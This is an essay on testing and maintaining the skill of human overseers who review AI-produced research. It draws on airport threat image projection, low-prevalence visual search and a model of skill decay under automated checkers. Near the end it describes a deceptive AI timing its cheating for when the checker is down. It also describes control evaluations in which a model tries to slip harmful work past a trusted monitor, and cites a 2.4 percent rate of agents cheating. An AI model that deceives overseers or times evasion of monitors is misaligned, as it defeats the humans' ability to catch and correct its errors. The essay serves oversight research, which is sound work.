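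The false threats are not always convincing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined a European airport where screeners found 88 percent of them. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images, in which the researchers had deliberately included extra missed ones. After a correction for this, the share judged unrealistic was 34 percent. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found fault with 65 percent of the images when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was inside a bag.

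Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the 88 percent figure likely overstates how many real ones the screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more false threats also do better on a separate certification test. The ratings may be inaccurate, because screeners rarely see a real bomb and may not know what one looks like.

Covert tests of airport security have given much worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. The figure comes from American tests in 2015 in which undercover investigators carried mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints. Those tests also covered searches of people's bodies, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 88 percent. But it is a good reason for a laboratory to have outsiders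 occasionally covertly submit a flawed result to its whole review process, as well as testing reviewers one at a time.

A laboratory could also copy the study of realism by asking overseers, after a test, which packages they thought somebody had altered and why. If they mention odd formatting or a change in the agent's writing style, they may have learned to recognise signs of editing instead of errors in research.

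### When errors are rare

False threats may also help with attention, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Overseers' targets might be similarly rare, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner confirmed cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' cases.

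Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognise one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d′, differed by only 0.13 (95 percent interval −0.11 to 0.37). The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the 1.80 figure may be too high.

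Another reason to score tests by d′ is that overseers flag more packages when they expect more errors. If half of the packages in a test contain errors, the overseers' hit rate will overestimate how many errors they would catch in ordinary work, but their d′ should be about right.

Making people more willing to report rare targets is difficult. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

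Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered single targets through the task instead, much as airports do. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained one. In some sessions the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed very low. Becker and colleagues also cite research that found higher detection at airports using false threat images than at those without them. Outsiders cannot easily check such results because performance data from the airport system are classified.

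The benefit may not extend to harder judgements. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked volunteers to find fuzzy discs that resembled tumours on a mammogram. In one method, two people examined every image. In the other, one person examined each image, and the time saved was used to add images with known targets, which raised the share with a target from 4 to 44 percent. People reported more real targets with the second method, but also more false ones, and the researchers found no convincing gain in the ability to tell the two apart (d′). Only 14 people did the initial searches, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Still, a laboratory with time to plant errors in daily work should ask whether a second reviewer would be a better use of it.

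If the laboratory does plant errors in daily work, it would not need many. Where 2.4 percent of real results contain a serious error, adding about eight flawed packages to every 100 real ones raises the share to 10 percent. The laboratory would have to tell reviewers about each planted error promptly and withdraw the package before anyone used it. But it should probably not also tell reviewers each time they correctly accept a package. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every item, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

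### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan use the same scale to model why a better automated checker can lead an organisation to train less. In their model, a person and an automated checker contribute independent evidence, so the squares of their d′ values add. A person with a d′ of 1.5 and a checker with a d′ of 2.0 have a combined d′ of √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5.

Training therefore usually improves detection less when the checker works. Suppose training raises the person's d′ from 1.5 to 1.8. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the person alone finds 70 percent of errors instead of 59. With the checker, detection rises only from 89 to 92 percent.

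Each period, the organisation decides how much to spend on practice and training, and it bears the full harm from any errors it misses. Its people lose 15 percent of their skill each period unless the organisation replaces the loss. A working checker has a 3 percent chance of being out of action in the next period, and failures tend to last. The table compares three organisations that have gone a long time without a failure and differ only in their checkers. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent throughout.

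| Checker's own d′ | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with checker | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model rather than from measurements. The gap in detection narrows during a long failure because an organisation that has let its skills fade starts retraining immediately.

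Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the worst. The best checker is therefore a sensible choice if errors are equally common at all times, but a bad one if they cluster when the checker is down. That could happen if a new AI model both confuses the checker and makes unfamiliar mistakes. A deceptive AI system might also wait until the checker is down, when 78.5 percent of errors would get through. The model behind these figures does not include an AI system that chooses when to cheat.

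An organisation has even less reason to train if others suffer from its mistakes. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm finds 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. A laboratory whose flawed safety research could hurt people elsewhere is in a similar position.

During a failure, reviewers can partly make up for lost skill by being more suspicious. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, its detection rate at the start of the failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. Laboratories can often tolerate the extra false alarms because most of their decisions can wait.

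The main result could fail in practice if experts get more out of a checker's warnings than beginners do. A better checker could then make training more valuable. A laboratory can check for this by testing its overseers with and without the checker. If the checker raises squared d′ more for the laboratory's best people than for its weakest, the model is a poor guide to its situation.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

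An organisation needs a larger reserve of skill when skill fades faster or new training takes longer to help. In Gan and Gan's formula, if a share q of skill survives each period and new training first helps after L periods, the organisation must start with at least 1/q^(L−1) times the skill it needs. In their example, 90 percent of skill survives each period and training first helps after four periods, so the organisation must start with at least 1.372 times the skill it needs.

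The calculation measures skill as squared d′ minus the squared d′ of an untrained person. Suppose a laboratory wants its overseers to find 90 percent of errors at a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and untrained staff have a d′ of 0.5. That takes a d′ of 2.56, so the required skill is 2.56² − 0.5², or about 6.3. Multiplying this by 1.372 gives about 8.7. Overseers at that level would find about 96 percent of errors on the day the checker failed. A team that found exactly 90 percent on that day would find about 82 percent three periods later.

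The loss rate and the delay are again invented, and a laboratory would have to measure its own. The laboratory would need a smaller reserve if new people were already in training, if the checker came back sooner, or if working without the checker quickly restored people's skill.

### Turning scores into rules

Gan and Gan borrow three rules from reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. Test records could help set that minimum. If overseers need a skill level of 6.3 and lose 10 percent of it each period, practice and training must add about 0.63 each period. If ten hours of unaided checking appears from the records to add 0.2, the minimum would be about 32 hours.

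To estimate these rates, the laboratory would compare each person's score with their previous score and with how much they had practised and trained in between. Chance errors in the scores would make skill seem to fade faster than it does, because an overseer who was lucky on one test will usually do worse on the next. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring the two halves of each test separately and using one half to separate real skill from luck in the other.

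The tests can also show whether overseers defer too much to the checker. If the person scores 1.5 and the checker 2.0 when each works alone, they should score about 2.5 together. A joint score of 2.1 would mean either that they tend to miss the same errors or that the person isn't using the checker's evidence well. Regularly testing the checker on new cases from current work can also show that it has got worse before anyone has declared a failure.

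Gan and Gan call these proposals assessment questions, not a validated checklist. They propose a randomised study to find out whether automated checking weakens people's skills. Every team would eventually get a new checker, in random order, so that researchers could compare teams that had it with teams still waiting. Researchers would test everyone before the first team got the checker and repeatedly afterwards, always with the checker off, and record how much people practised. They would also account for changes over time that affected all the teams, such as a new AI model. Some teams, chosen in a separate random draw, would get extra training to test whether it prevents any loss of skill.

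This design could separate lost skill from the other explanations that remain open in the Polish colonoscopy study. It would need many people, because the expected loss is smaller than the error in measuring one person. In the model, the organisation with the middle checker would lose 0.37 units of skill in a period without practice or training, while a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures one person's squared d′ with a standard error of about 0.8. A laboratory with a dozen overseers would probably have to join with others. It would also have to start before its staff came to depend on the new checker, because the study needs a baseline score.

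If skill held steady despite less practice, laboratories could worry less about reserves. If it fell only in teams without extra training, laboratories would have a good reason to pay for that training.

### Errors nobody thought to plant

The main limit of planted errors is that they test overseers only on mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Suppose overseers find 60 percent of the planted errors and 12 genuine ones in the same set of work. If the genuine errors were as easy to find as the planted ones, the work contained 20 genuine errors and eight remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because the hardest errors to find are also the hardest to think of, and so are less likely to be planted.

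Practice with planted errors could even narrow people's attention. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the added targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had added more often. Similarly, an overseer who has practised mostly on finding leaked data may check the training set first and never ask whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The effect may be weaker in research review, which resembles a letter search much less than baggage screening does, but it is a good reason to plant many kinds of error.

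AI systems can help by inventing errors that people would not. In control evaluations, researchers have a model try to get harmful work past a monitor. In some of the safeguards they test, the monitor is a weaker but trusted model that chooses suspicious outputs for people to audit, and the researchers assume that an audit always exposes an attack. Gan and Gan suggest giving the attacks to human auditors as planted errors, to measure how often they catch them. If the monitor sends 80 percent of attacks to auditors who catch 60 percent of those, the safeguard stops only 48 percent of attacks.

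A laboratory can also estimate how well its overseers find unfamiliar kinds of error by keeping a few kinds out of all practice sessions and using them only in tests. If overseers find 60 percent of the errors of kinds they have practised and 20 percent of the others, 20 percent is the better guess for a new kind of error. Even that may be too high, because the test includes only errors that somebody was able to think of.
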